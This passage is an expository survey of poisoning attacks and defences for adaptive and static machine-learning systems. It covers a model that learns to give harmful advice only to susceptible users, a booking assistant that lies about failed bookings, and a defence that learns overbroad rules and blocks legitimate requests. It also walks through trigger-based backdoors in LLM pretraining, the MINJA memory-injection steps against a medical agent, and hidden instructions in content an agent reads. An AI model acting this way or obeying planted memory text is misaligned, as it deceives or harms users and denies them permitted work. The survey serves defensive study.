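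The group's small size offers little protection because the model can distinguish these users from the others. Ratings from the other 98% mostly change how the model responds to users like those who gave them, so they don't correct its behaviour towards the 2%. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that forms without an attacker, with a type of user as the trigger instead of a secret word.

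Tests of average behaviour are unlikely to detect harmful advice given to susceptible users. Even if the model gave such advice to every susceptible user, that would affect only 2% of therapy users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Reading the model's written reasoning might not help much either. When a trained model reasoned before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

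Two remedies were only partly successful. Adding safety examples during training improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. The other remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings. But the assistant learned instead to talk people out of booking, which the filter didn't flag as harmful. For instance, it questioned whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

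In the therapy setting, the filter flagged most harmful conversations, but the model learned to produce them anyway. The model had trained only on borderline conversations that the filter allowed, and apparently generalised from mildly bad advice to much worse advice. A filter that judges one conversation at a time can miss this, because the problem comes from which permitted responses users rate more highly.

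The simulated users are the main weakness of this work. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made those users reward bad advice, and they call one of their other settings unrealistic. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion weights. The researchers reply that only a small minority of real users needs to reward bad advice for the problem to arise, which is a fair answer for the therapy setting. The GPT-4o update supports the general concern, since real ratings probably pushed a much larger model towards telling people what they wanted to hear, but it doesn't show that the model singled out vulnerable people.

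An attacker could try to create the same pattern deliberately. Williams and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest that users could deliberately or accidentally train a model to behave harmfully only towards people who share their profile. For example, someone selling a fake cure could open accounts that all mention the same rare disease and upvote any reply that favours his product. Few honest users would share that profile, so few honest ratings would correct the model before a real patient asked for advice.

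## What static models are exposed to instead

Freezing the model would stop the seller of the fake cure, because his upvotes would no longer change any weights. It would also stop every other attack that works through updates in deployment. But freezing makes some attacks easier and has no effect on others.

### A fixed target that ages

An attacker who wants to evade a static model can try as often as he likes against the same weights. If each rewording of a spam message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, he has a 63% chance of finding one that works within 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 3,000. If the weights are public, he can make all his attempts on his own computer, where no operator will notice them. If he finds a rewording that works a week into a 90-day release cycle, he can use it for the remaining 83 days against every provider that runs the same filter. An adaptive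 filter might learn to block it within a day of the first reports.

The operator can still act before the next release, for example by adding a rule in front of the model, as OpenAI did with its overnight change to ChatGPT's system prompt. But such a rule usually covers only the reported trick, and the weights that caused the mistake remain in use.

A static model also gets worse as the world changes, even if nobody targets it. The best measurements come from malware detection. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. They trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

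| Apps from | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The other three types missed between 64% and 70% of malware in the last period. False alarms became rarer, so an operator who heard only from people whose apps were wrongly blocked might think the detector was improving.

The results behind these averages vary widely from year to year. Malware authors didn't cause all of the decline, since Android and ordinary apps changed too. Detectors also get worse at different rates. On an older collection of apps, a LightGBM detector trained on 2012 data missed 22% of malware from 2013 and 45% of malware from 2015 to 2018.

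Researchers overlooked much of this ageing for years. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that published scores of up to 0.99 out of 1 for Android malware detection were too high, partly because the experiments trained detectors on data newer than the test data. This could never happen in real use, and it hides ageing because the detector has already seen later malware.

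Retraining helps, though it is hard to say how much. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers that never changed with ones retrained on every new batch of 50 samples. Retraining made the classifiers much more accurate, and retraining only when the data seemed to have shifted worked nearly as well. However, the researchers tuned every classifier on its test samples, so they describe the results as an upper bound on performance. The classifiers also had to tell malware families apart, a task in which the classes are easier to balance than when finding malware among harmless apps. The extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' study, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

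None of these experiments included an attacker who tampered with the new training data. Even so, a frozen detector that misses half of all malware within three years is hard to justify as a way to avoid poisoning, unless the operator has good reason to think that attackers control many of the labels.

### Poisoning before release

Static models also learn from untrusted input, but only before release. Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported how much of that text an attacker would need to control to poison a model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, generally giving larger models more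 text.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. The attack worked on every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

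Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. A fixed number probably suffices because the clean data do little to reverse the training steps taken on the poisoned examples, which is also why honest ratings did little to protect the model that learned about "wags". The pattern also held when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

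Publishing 250 web pages may not be enough to plant a backdoor in a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and a fairly harmless one, and more complex behaviours might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors planted in this first stage of training survive the fine-tuning and safety training that follow, and they call earlier findings on that question inconclusive. In a separate test, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour.

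The attacker also has to publish his documents without knowing whether the developer will collect them or filter them out, and he can't see the result until the model comes out.

### Fixed weights with a shared memory

Many language model agents (models that carry out tasks using tools) keep notes between conversations. Their weights stay fixed, but text from an outsider can still affect later answers if the agent saves it.

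The best-known attack of this kind, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user account (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*). One of its targets was an agent that answers medical staff's questions from a patient database. The agent saves each question with its own reasoning, and when a new question arrives, it retrieves the most similar saved records as examples to follow. The goal was to make the agent answer questions about patient A with patient B's data.

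The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now saved under B. The agent accepts this, writes "Data of A saved under B" as its first reasoning step, and saves the exchange. The attacker then asks again with a shorter note. The agent now retrieves its earlier record, so it tends to repeat the false step, and eventually it does so without any note. The last record pairs an ordinary question about A with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves that record and copies the mistake.

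Across agents for medicine, shopping and general questions, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the false reasoning, and 76.8% of victims' later questions led to wrong results. Swapping patients worked 57% of the time, and swapping medicines worked 90% of the time. The attack assumes that all users share one memory. The medical agent also saved every exchange, because its users couldn't easily tell whether an answer was right.

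Later work has questioned how well the attack works against a memory that already holds honest records. In Sunil, Sinha and colleagues' *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), six existing records cut the success rate from 62% to 6.67% with one language model and from 52.94% to 0% with another. In Dong and colleagues' earlier tests of larger memories, raising the number of honest questions from 25 to 100 cut the success rate for swapping patients from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rate stayed above 80% for medicines and shopping.

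The two papers differ in what the honest records were about. Dong and colleagues chose honest questions unrelated to the victim, so those records seldom competed with the attacker's. In Sunil and colleagues' test, two of the six records concerned the targeted patient, and the agent could retrieve only three records at a time. Patients whom staff often ask about may therefore be safer than new patients. Sunil and colleagues' test used only one pair of patients and an attacker who asked two questions instead of fifteen, so it doesn't show that a more persistent attacker would fail.

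Other evidence suggests that realistic memories weaken MINJA. *MEMSAD* (2026) found that the agent's exposure to MINJA's records fell by a factor of 4.6 in a store of 1,000 entries. *MemPoison* (2026) found the attack less effective against systems that select and compress what they save, because compression can remove the false reasoning. But the agent in the *MEMSAD* test retrieved the records of another attack, AgentPoison, every time the attacker's optimised trigger appeared. AgentPoison requires direct write access to the memory, which an ordinary user shouldn't have.

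Giving each user a separate memory would stop MINJA, unless the attacker took over the victim's account. It would not stop the attacks in Dash, Ge and colleagues' *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), where the attacker has no account and puts text in web pages, emails or documents that the agent will read. The text may tell the agent to remember something, or look like a useful fact that the agent's instructions say to save. If an agent summarises long sessions before it runs out of space, the attacker can repeat a claim in several documents to make it seem important. On average, the attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time against two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Agents that saved and retrieved more were easier to attack, so an operator can't remove the risk without making the memory less useful.

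### Skills and rules that agents write for themselves

Some agents go further and turn their experience into instructions. After a batch of tasks, a language model reviews what worked and writes "skills", which the agent loads for similar work later. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can't edit the skills but can add tasks to those the agent learns from. The attacker takes 20 ordinary tasks and attaches the same instruction to each, describing what to do whenever a trigger appears.

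The backdoor works only if the agent writes the rule into a skill, loads that skill when it meets the trigger, and follows the rule, and if following the rule has the effect the attacker wants. If each of the four stages works 90% of the time given that the earlier ones did, the whole attack works about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Improving one stage can ruin another. In one test of a simpler method, a change in wording made the agent write the rule into its skills 80% of the time instead of 40%, but the agent then never loaded those skills.

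Lin and colleagues' method identifies which stage is failing and rewrites the instruction to fix it. It made the agent add an unwanted action, such as directing users to a malicious link, in 79.6% of tasks that contained the trigger, compared with 37.6% and 27.8% for two simpler methods. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.1 percentage points on average, so a routine test would probably not reveal the attack.

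The attacker has to know how the agent learns and which tasks it learns from, and he rehearses the attack on a copy. It seems plausible that he would know this about an open-source agent that practises on public tasks, but much less so if a company writes its own. He must also get the trigger into a later task. He doesn't need to know which language model the victim uses, because instructions rehearsed on other models often worked as well.

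An agent can also learn a harmful rule from accurate feedback. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested a defence called SED, which reviews an agent's actions and writes a new security rule after each harmful one. They hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly identified the harm. But the rule SED wrote could be so broad that it classed adding anyone to a channel as dangerous.

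The agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people before this episode, but only 18 afterwards. It still did unrelated tasks and resisted all 60 repeats of the original attack, so an operator who counted only blocked attacks would think the defence was working perfectly. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes likewise used correct spam reports to make the filter misclassify legitimate mail.

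The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 all ignored it, so SED had nothing to learn from. More direct attempts to corrupt the defence also failed. For example, false records of harmful actions did not work in any of ten trials. But SED sometimes misclassified a legitimate action as harmful, and could then learn an unnecessary restriction without an attacker.

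Noor and Jiang tried two remedies. In a separate set of runs, poisoning had cut success on legitimate requests to 52%. The first remedy, showing SED a similar but legitimate request as it wrote the rule, raised success to 82%. The second, automatically testing each new rule on legitimate requests, raised it to 88%. With a different agent, the first remedy worked better than the second. Neither restored full performance with either agent.

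*Membrane* (2026) found the same imbalance in another defence that learns from examples. When 20% of the examples were malicious, successful attacks rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. Developers who test such defences only for missed attacks may therefore overlook the more likely damage.

### Stored text compared with weights

Stored notes are easier to inspect than weights, because a person can read a note but can't tell from a weight which rating changed it. Checking what gets stored can still be unreliable. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious queries before the agent saved them. With a prompt written for the patient-swapping attack, it caught 131 of that attack's 135 malicious queries but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. With a general prompt, it caught 123 of the patient queries but wrongly flagged 34 of 50 honest ones.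 *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack in which each stored experience looks harmless but the combination causes harm, so checking the notes one at a time would miss it.

Deleting text is much easier than deleting something a model has learned. In the one-word spam filter, the spammer's false report moves θ from 0.2 to 0.12. Suppose an honest customer then reports as spam a message that contains "refund" twice, which moves θ to 0.272. If the operator tries to undo the spammer's report by adding back the 0.08, θ becomes 0.352, but without the spammer it would have been 0.32. Subtracting the false report's effect doesn't work because that report also made the later honest one move θ further. To remove it exactly, the operator would have to restore the earlier parameters and repeat the later training.

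An operator can remove a note completely by deleting it, but only if he can find it and everything the agent has since based on it. Dash and colleagues say that current agents have no robust way to track where a memory came from. The MINJA attack works because the agent copies old records when it writes new ones, and an agent that revises its own skills may build later steps around a poisoned one.

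A note planted in an agent's memory affects only the people who share that memory, and only the answers for which the agent retrieves it. A retrieved note can determine the answer by itself, which a single rating used in training almost never does. A change to shared weights can also affect inputs the attacker never thought of. Giving each customer a separate store of notes also costs far less than giving each a separate set of weights.

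### What updates reveal about their data

Attackers may also want to find out what data was used in an update instead of influencing the update. If they can query a model before and after it trains on new data, any difference in its answers is a clue to what the data contained.

*Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated an attack that recovers information about the images used to update a classifier. The attacker sends the same inputs to the classifier before and after the update, then passes the differences between its outputs to a second network. The attacker trains this network beforehand by updating practice models. It can infer the class of a newly added image and reconstruct a rough version of it. The attacker needs data similar to the operator's to build the practice models, and the update has to be small.

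For language models, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, scored each phrase by adding up the change in probability of its tokens:

score = Σ [p_new(token | preceding text) − p_old(token | preceding text)]

Suppose a company updates a model on its emails. The old model gives the word "Northwind" a 1% chance after "our merger with", and the new one gives it 40%. The word adds the difference, 0.39, to the phrase's score, which suggests that the emails discuss such a merger. A common phrase such as "thank you very much" is likely under both versions, so it scores close to zero. The researchers planted phrases in the update data and could recover some of them by searching for phrases with high scores.

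Frequent updates make any one user's contribution easier to pick out because each update contains less data. A quarterly release mixes material from a great many people, while a daily update for one small company might reflect only a few conversations. But even a frequent update can be large. Each of Composer's five-hour cycles uses billions of tokens, which should make a single user's contribution hard to pick out.

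Gradients can reveal even more. Suppose a message contains "refund" twice and "invoice" once, and a spam filter with one weight per word makes an error of −0.6. The gradient, which is the error times the word counts, is −1.2 for "refund", −0.6 for "invoice" and zero for every other word. Anyone who sees the gradient can tell which words the message contained and in what proportions. Zhu, Liu and Han extended this to neural networks in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) by starting from random inputs and adjusting them until their gradient matched that of the private data.

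Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some of the strongest later attacks relied on information that a real attacker might lack, such as the private labels, and did much worse without it. Averaging gradients over many examples also makes reconstruction harder. Secure aggregation hides individual gradients from the server, but it also hides malicious ones.

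Removing data from a model can also leak information. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, showed that comparing a model's answers before and after someone's record is removed can reveal that the record was in the training data. An operator who repairs a poisoned model by removing a customer's data may therefore expose that customer to anyone who kept the old version's answers.

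Static models can also leak data, since they can memorise parts of their training data and successive releases allow the same comparison. A shared memory may be the most direct leak, because the agent can retrieve one user's record while answering another user.

### Static, memory-equipped and adaptive systems

Whether freezing a model makes it safer depends on how fast its task changes and how much honest data there would be to counteract an attacker's. A malware detector faces attackers who constantly change their methods, so it becomes much less effective if it isn't updated. A general chatbot benefits less from daily updates, and few honest users would notice or correct a false claim about an obscure subject.

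| | Static model | Static model with memory | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Training data before release; inputs that evade the model in use | The same, plus any text or task that the agent may save | The same as a static model, plus labels, ratings and model updates in use |
| Persistence | Evasions work until a patch or new release; a backdoor stays while the model is in service | Until someone deletes the note and whatever the agent based on it | Until honest data or a rollback undoes the change; honest data may never undo a rare trigger |
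| Reach | Every copy of the model | People who share the memory, when the agent retrieves the note | Everyone who shares the changed weights, on inputs with overlapping gradients |
| Detection | Tests stay valid for the same inputs, but miss unknown triggers and don't reflect new conditions | Staff can read the notes, but harmful ones can look ordinary | Each update makes earlier tests out of date, and legitimate change can hide an attack |
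| Repair | Add a filter now and retrain for the next release | Delete the note, if the operator can find it and its copies | Train on corrected data, or restore an earlier checkpoint and repeat the honest updates |

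## Limiting how much any input can change the model

An operator who needs a model to keep learning, such as the maker of a malware detector, can limit how much outsiders' data changes it. Some limits apply to people before they contribute anything, and others apply to each example as it arrives or to the update itself. All of these limits also slow down learning from honest people, especially those with unusual needs.

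### Who may contribute

The simplest limit is a cap on how many labels or ratings the operator counts from each person. Without one, a single spammer could file 10,000 false reports and have them all counted. But the operator can only apply the cap to each account, and one person can open many accounts, as in sybil attacks on federated learning.

Most platforms try to prevent this by texting a code to each new user's phone, but there is a large market for access to phone numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge runs an index of these prices for more than 500 social media and commercial platforms. Writing for Euronews, Min (2025) reported prices as low as 8 cents, and The Jerusalem Post gave a typical price of less than 30 US cents.

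Suppose an operator counts only one rating per account and each account costs an attacker 30 cents. The 200 rated responses that taught a model about "wags" would cost $60, and the 111 false answers that kept a good article off the help site would cost about $33. Once the site had plenty of honest data, the attacker would need 230,000 fake visits, which would cost $69,000. A per-account cap therefore helps most where honest data are already abundant. The real costs would be higher, because a platform may still block a verified account and the attacker has to make the accounts behave like real customers.

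Stricter checks exclude more honest people. An operator could allow one account per internet address, but *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) notes that this causes serious problems for people who share an address, as students in a dormitory might. The limit also fails against an attacker who controls a block of addresses.

Per-person caps most affect small groups of active contributors. Suppose 20 volunteers each send 500 corrections to a translation system for a language with few speakers. A cap of 50 per person would reduce their 10,000 corrections to 1,000. The same cap would remove nothing for a major language with 100,000 users who each send two corrections. The operator could raise the cap for accounts with a long record of accurate corrections, though a patient attacker can build such a record too.

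### Filtering examples as they arrive

The operator can still reject individual examples from a contributor it has accepted. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) examines simple filters for classifiers that take one gradient step per example. In the study, the attacker knows the filter's rule and sends only examples that pass it.

The simplest filter rejects any example whose features are too large. Wang and colleagues prove that this filter is always weak, because an attacker can send many small examples that all push the weights toward a chosen target. Getting ten times closer to that target takes only a fixed number of extra examples. A tighter size limit forces the attacker to send more examples, but it also rejects more legitimate ones.

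A centroid filter rejects an example that is too far from the average of the class named on its label. The Slab filter, which did best in the tests, measures distance only along the line between the two class averages. For an example x with label y, it calculates

|(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two classes and μ_y is the average of the class the label names. It rejects the example if the result is above a threshold.

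Suppose a spam filter has two features, one for sales language and one for an odd phrase. Spam averages 1 on sales language and legitimate mail averages −1, while both average 0 on the odd phrase. With a suitable threshold, Slab accepts a message labelled as spam only if its sales score is between 0.5 and 1.5, and a message labelled as legitimate only if its sales score is between −1.5 and −0.5. Every accepted message, including the attacker's, teaches the model that sales language indicates spam, so the attacker can't reverse that association however many messages he sends.

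However, Slab ignores the odd phrase because the two classes have the same average on it, so the attacker can still use the phrase to plant a backdoor. Wang and colleagues left backdoors and other targeted attacks to future work, so their results for Slab apply only to attacks on the classifier as a whole.

The three filters were tested on tumour diagnosis, two pairs of image classes and film reviews. In the more realistic tests, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream, couldn't choose when his examples arrived, and tried to cause errors throughout. Slab gave the best protection on all four datasets and the size filter gave the least. The error rate was usually lowest when the threshold kept 70% or 90% of the honest examples. Stricter thresholds discarded so much honest data that the model learned too slowly, while looser ones let the attacker change it too fast.

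The difficulty of the task mattered as much as the choice of filter. Film reviews were the hardest to protect, and with a weak filter the attacker caused more than one error, on average, for each example he sent. Wang and colleagues explain why with two extreme cases, both using only the size filter. In the first, a single feature determines the right answer, so any one honest example is enough to train the model. An attacker who adds one example for every ten honest ones can then cause errors on at most 10% of honest examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features and each honest example contains only one of them. The same attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples.

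In the second case, about 10,000 honest examples and 1,000 of the attacker's arrive between two honest examples of the same feature. Each of the attacker's examples can push all 10,000 weights at once, by up to a hundredth as much as an honest example pushes its own weight. Together, the attacker's examples could push each weight up to ten times as far as the one honest example does. Rare needs are like these features because few people teach the model about them and anyone can undo what it learned.

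### Filters that use the model's own judgement

An operator can also reject new examples whose labels the current model rates as unlikely. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, 2019) tested a filter that rejected any example whose label the model gave a probability below 10%. The model classified handwritten digits, and an attacker supplied a tenth of the data to try to make it confuse 6s with 9s. Without the filter, the attack raised the error rate between those digits from 12% to 25%. With the filter, the attack had no effect. The filter also didn't reduce accuracy when there was no attack.

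The attack was not designed to get past this filter. An attacker who knew the threshold could send only examples whose false labels the model considered 15% likely, shifting the model gradually. Collinge and colleagues accept that their defence would push attackers towards subtler and more persistent methods.

This filter also rejects the reports that an adaptive model needs most. When a new scam appears, a spam classifier may give the messages a 95% probability of being legitimate. The first customers to report them as spam are then submitting a label with a probability of only 5%, so the filter rejects it and the model learns nothing from their reports. Collinge and colleagues warn that a stricter threshold makes the model adapt less to real change. The digits in their test did not change over time, so the test couldn't measure this effect.

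An operator can also test each update on trusted data, as Fang and colleagues did in federated learning, and reject any example that makes the model worse. Suppose the one-word spam filter is at θ = 0.2 and a customer reports as legitimate a message that contains "refund" three times. The update would lower θ to 0.02, and the filter would then miss a known spam message that also contains the word three times, so the operator would reject the report. That is the right decision if a spammer sent the report, but a bookkeeper who handles refunds would submit the same one, and her correspondence would keep going to the junk folder.

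Like the earlier test on known intrusions, this one misses damage that the trusted data don't cover. It would catch a dictionary attack, but not an attack on one competitor's bid unless the trusted set included a similar bid.

### When a whole batch is hostile

A filter that looks for unusual examples has little to detect when a whole task is poisoned, as in Pawlak and colleagues' tests. It can also fail when only part of the task is poisoned. If an attacker supplies seven examples out of ten, the filter treats those as normal and the three legitimate ones as unusual.

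A filter that compares examples with older trusted data doesn't need an honest majority in each batch. But it could reject the first messages from a new group of customers who write in a dialect missing from that data.

Hu and Duan's defence compares updates instead of examples. It measures how much the updates from the latest two tasks differ, and raises an alarm if the difference is well above the recent average. The comparison doesn't show which task caused the alarm, so the defence discards both and restores the model from before them. In tests with 100 image tasks, ten of them poisoned, it detected every attack. With a pretrained image model, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. The model's accuracy during the attacks had given little sign that anything was wrong.

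If the ten poisoned tasks arrive separately, the operator may lose ten honest tasks too. This may be acceptable when later tasks cover the same material, but not when a discarded task was the only one about a rare condition. The defence also becomes less effective as attacks become more common. For linear models, Hu and Duan limit the error from poisoning to an amount that grows with K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total. With ten poisoned tasks, this limit shrinks as honest tasks accumulate. If one task in ten is always poisoned, K²/T equals T/100, which keeps growing, so the guarantee becomes useless. If nearly every task is poisoned, the defence discards everything.

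Another option is to keep some clean examples from earlier tasks and mix them into each new one. In Hu and Duan's tests, a method that does this was more robust to the ten poisoned tasks than Elastic Weight Consolidation, which stores no examples. But it did much worse when the attacker frequently added carefully chosen noise to tasks.

### Smaller steps, clipping and noise

An operator who can't identify bad examples can limit the effect of every example. The simplest way is to lower the learning rate. But as with the running mean, this also slows recovery and doesn't reduce the effect of a steady attack.

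Collinge and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both speeds by combining the answers of two classifiers, one with a learning rate 1,000 times the other's. The weight given to each depends on how well it does on 200 trusted examples. Before the attack, the fast classifier had 92% of the weight. After the attacker began supplying 17% of the data, the weight shifted until the slow classifier had 92%, then shifted back once the fast one had recovered. While the slow classifier has most of the weight, however, customers get little benefit from honest reports, and an attacker might cause this deliberately. The method also works only against damage that the trusted examples reveal.

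Clipping limits the size of each example's gradient, just as a server can clip participants' updates in federated learning. DP-SGD, the common method for private training, clips every gradient, adds them up, and adds random noise to the total before updating the model. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), this can defend against poisoning because poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients that point in unusual directions, and clipping reduces their size while the noise obscures their direction.

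Honest examples of rare needs, like poisoned examples, are often few and have large gradients. The model makes larger errors on unusual cases, so clipping cuts their gradients more. Suppose the operator clips each gradient to a maximum size of 1 and adds noise with a typical size of 20 to the sum. A thousand customers who report a common scam can shift the sum by up to 1,000, far more than the noise. Ten patients who correct advice about a rare disease can shift it by at most 10, so the noise hides their corrections as well as it would hide ten false ones.

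### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single record has much influence on the result of training. Researchers devised it to protect the people in a dataset, because a model that hardly depends on someone's record can't reveal much about them. The same guarantee limits what an attacker can achieve by changing a record.

Training has to be random for the guarantee to hold, which is why the method adds noise. Let S be any set of possible models, such as all those that recommend a fake cure. Training is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record,

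P(model in S, trained on D′) ≤ e^ε · P(model in S, trained on D)

A small ε means strong protection. At ε = 0.1, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.1, or about 1.11.

An attacker with k records can change them one at a time, and each change multiplies the limit by e^ε, so the limit for all k records is e^(kε), which grows exponentially with k. The table shows the resulting limits at ε = 0.1 for an outcome that would have a 0.1% chance without the attack.

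| Records the attacker controls | Largest possible factor | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 148 | 15% |
| 100 | about 22,000 | 100% |

The protection is good against ten false records but useless against 100, where the guarantee no longer excludes anything. With the 200 ratings used to teach a model about "wags", the factor would be about 485 million. Lowering ε to 0.01 would reduce the factor for 100 records to 2.7, but that requires adding much more noise. A cap on records per account also matters, because k counts records, not people.

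In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) set a minimum on the number of records an attacker must change to move a model towards what he wants. They scored the model by how far it is from his goal. To divide the expected score by τ, he must change at least (ln τ)/ε records, where ε is the learner's privacy parameter. At ε = 0.1, he must change at least seven records to halve the expected score and at least 24 to cut it to a tenth.

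Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole dataset and the training method, but not the random noise. In their experiments on two simple differentially private learners, attacks worked once the attacker could change enough records, but did less damage than the theoretical limit allows. The researchers suggest that differential privacy may protect better than the theory predicts. A stronger attack might have done more damage, though, so an operator shouldn't rely on this extra protection.

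DP-SGD gives a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Even a small δ makes a difference. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the attacker's expected cost starts at half its maximum. If δ were zero, he could never reduce the cost to zero, but with δ at one in 100,000, the guarantee can't rule that out once he controls 86 records, by Ma and colleagues' formula.

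These formulas apply to true records as well as false ones. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of learning the right advice about a rare disease without corrections from ten patients. At ε = 0.1, their corrections can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. An operator can't relax the limit for ten patients without also relaxing it for ten attackers, unless it can tell them apart some other way. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Abstract Gradient Training* that private training risks discriminatory effects.

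An operator could lessen this problem by having a specialist check the patients' corrections, then training on the confirmed ones as trusted data, without the limit. This takes staff time for every rare subject, and it helps only people who know the model is wrong and whose corrections someone can check.

### Certificates for a fixed set of changes

A certificate is a proof that no attack of a stated kind can do more than a stated amount of damage to a particular learner. Testing against known attacks can't prove this, because an untried attack might do more damage. Some certificates are based on differential privacy, and others on direct analysis of the training process.

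Sosnin and colleagues calculate a range for each parameter that contains every value it could have reached, given what the attacker may change. In the one-word spam filter, suppose θ is 0.2 and a report about a message with "refund" twice may be true or false. After the update, θ is 0.32 if the label says spam and 0.12 if it says legitimate. An honest spam report about a similar message then raises θ from 0.12 to 0.272, or from 0.32 to 0.392. Either way, the filter sends a message with "refund" twice to the junk folder, so the attacker's choice of label did not affect that decision.

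Tracking exact combinations takes too much computation when a model has millions of parameters. A faster method tracks the range of θ and the range of the gradient separately. It has to allow for the smallest θ combined with the smallest step, even though the smallest θ produces the largest step. In the example, this widens the final range from 0.272–0.392 to 0.192–0.472. The lower end would let the message into the inbox, so the method can't certify the decision, although it is safe. Any decision the method certifies is safe, but it fails to certify some safe decisions. Sosnin and colleagues also use slower calculations that give tighter ranges.

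Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied how many labels an attacker must change to alter one prediction. They proved that finding the exact number is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, a simple type of model, which means that no known method stays fast on every large dataset. They therefore calculated upper and lower limits for it.

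### Certificates against an attacker who reacts

An attacker on a live system can watch the model and adapt. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first general method for certifying a learner against such attacks. The method assumes that each new example has a small, fixed probability of coming from the attacker. The attacker knows the current parameters and everything that happened before, and can send any example from a fixed, limited set. The certificate bounds the average damage the attacker can do in the long run.

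The method needs a function λ that assigns a number to every possible setting of the parameters. Suppose one can show that, whatever the parameters θ are and whatever the attacker sends,

damage(θ) + expected λ(next θ) − λ(θ) ≤ B

Adding up the inequality over many steps cancels every λ except the first and last. Divided by a large number of steps, these two hardly matter, so the average damage can't exceed B. The inequality covers every choice the attacker could make at every step, so there is no need to work out his best plan.

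For example, a simple model might keep a running mean m of the requests it receives, with each request moving m a tenth of the way towards its value. Honest requests are 0, but each request has a one-in-ten chance of coming from an attacker, who can send any value between −1 and 1. The damage at each step is m². With λ(m) = 8m², the current damage plus the expected change in λ at the next update is never more than 0.018, which certifies that the long-run average damage can't exceed 0.018. The highest average an attacker can achieve is about 0.0147, by always sending 1, so the certified bound is about a fifth too high.

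The running mean described earlier could drift without limit because the region of accepted inputs moved with it. This can't happen here, because the set of inputs the attacker can use stays fixed. An operator who uses the certificate has to be sure that the filter doesn't learn from the attacker's data.

The inequality applies to any learner, but finding a λ that gives a useful B is hard. Bose and colleagues do it for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers, using quadratic functions like the one above. They leave deep learning to future work. In their image tests, an existing network that the attacker couldn't change turned each picture into 30 numbers, and only a linear classifier that used those numbers kept learning. For human ratings of chatbot replies, they likewise trained a linear reward model on features from an existing language model. That certificate covers the reward model's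 errors but not those of a chatbot trained on its scores. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* says that the framework can protect reward models in reinforcement learning systems, a claim that goes further than these experiments.

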